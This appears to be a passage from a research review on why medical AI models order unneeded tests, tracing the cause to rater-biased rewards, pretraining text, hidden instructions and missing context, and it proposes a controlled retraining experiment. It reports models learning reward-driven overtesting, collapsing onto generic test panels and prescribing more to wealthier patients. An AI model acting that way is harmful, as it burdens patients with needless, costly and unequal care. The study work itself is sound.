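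Unneeded tests and diagnoses can also come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers. Published case reports favour unusual patients and long investigations. Ordinary medical practice also includes unneeded care, and a model can learn to repeat it. ERNIE Bot ordered more tests for patients who said they were well off (3.26 against 2.93) and prescribed them more drugs (4.45 against 3.73), though their symptoms were the same. Si and colleagues note that patients with better insurance or more money also tend to receive more care in real life. A model would more plausibly learn that pattern from descriptions of health care than from raters who prefer long answers.

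A model's instructions may also lead it to order more tests. The basic prompt in the Sequential Diagnosis benchmark tells the model to "make sure to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis" and doesn't mention cost, so some of o3's $7,850 may come from following that instruction. With the MAI-DxO instructions and no budget, the same model spent 40% less without any retraining. Commercial chatbots also run under instructions that users can't see, and a line such as "when in doubt, recommend further evaluation" could add tests to every answer.

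A model may also lack information that would make a test unnecessary. Williams and colleagues supplied only the history and examination from the first note, while the hospital's doctors could watch the patient for hours and see test results as they arrived. But missing context probably isn't the whole explanation. In the trials with simulated patients, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 covered 41% and 48% of a checklist of recommended questions and tests, while the physicians covered 26%. The models still recommended unnecessary tests far more often than the physicians did.

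A reward can encourage generic testing even if it doesn't use human preferences. Hsu and colleagues rewarded their model for correct diagnoses and for ordering tests that appeared in the case report. Without an extra term to keep its choices varied, the model tended to settle on the same few common panels for every patient. An auditor who saw only the finished model might easily have mistakenly blamed clinicians' labels for this repetition.

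### An experiment to separate the causes

The direct test is to train the same base model twice, once with a reward model that favours excess content and once with a corrected version. Everything else should stay the same, including the practice questions, the training algorithm and the examples used at the start to teach the model the right answer format. Both models then answer new cases, and clinicians mark the unneeded tests and diagnoses without knowing which model wrote which answer. The cases should include patients who need no tests.

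Adding the starting model, two sets of instructions and two amounts of patient information lets the experiment examine the other causes too.

| Comparison | What a difference in unneeded tests would suggest |
|---|---|
| Starting model against physicians | Overtesting learned from text or from the first example answers |
| Uncorrected reward against starting model | Overtesting added by reward training |
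| Corrected reward against uncorrected reward | The part due to the bias that the correction removes |
| Neutral instructions against cautious ones | The effect of instructions |
| Full patient record against a short summary | The effect of missing context |

Suppose the starting model recommends 1.0 unneeded tests per answer, the model trained with the uncorrected reward recommends 2.4, and the one trained with the corrected reward recommends 1.2. Training with the uncorrected reward then added 1.4 unneeded tests per answer, and the correction prevented 1.2 of them. The original 1.0 was there before reward training, so correcting the reward would not remove it. If the starting model had already recommended 2.3, training with the uncorrected reward would have added only 0.1.

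The evaluator must also check recall. If the correction lowers unneeded tests from 2.4 to 1.2 but also lowers recall from 80% to 60%, it may only have taught the model to recommend less of everything. A third training run that corrects only for length would show how much of the improvement depends on penalizing excess content.

The trained models should also have moved about equally far from the starting model. Otherwise the corrected reward might look better only because it was weaker and changed the model less. Training runs vary by chance, so each one needs repeating, ideally at least three times. By the same formula as for altered pairs, detecting a difference of 0.3 unneeded tests per answer would take about 263 cases if the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5.

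Two studies have done parts of this experiment. Ryu and colleagues compared several rubric rewards on one model, but counted unneeded sentences rather than unneeded tests. Hsu and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3.5-27B from the same starting point, each with a different reward. A reward for the diagnosis alone gave 69% accuracy on their easier benchmark. Adding credit for ordering the tests in the case report raised accuracy to 75%. Giving that credit only when the model's leading diagnosis was no further from the truth after the test raised accuracy to 77%, and cut the share of tests followed by a worse leading diagnosis from 15.2% to 4.6%. So the choice of reward can change how a model investigates a patient. But none of the three rewards came from clinicians' preferences, and the comparison did not include a clinician's count of the unneeded tests each version ordered.
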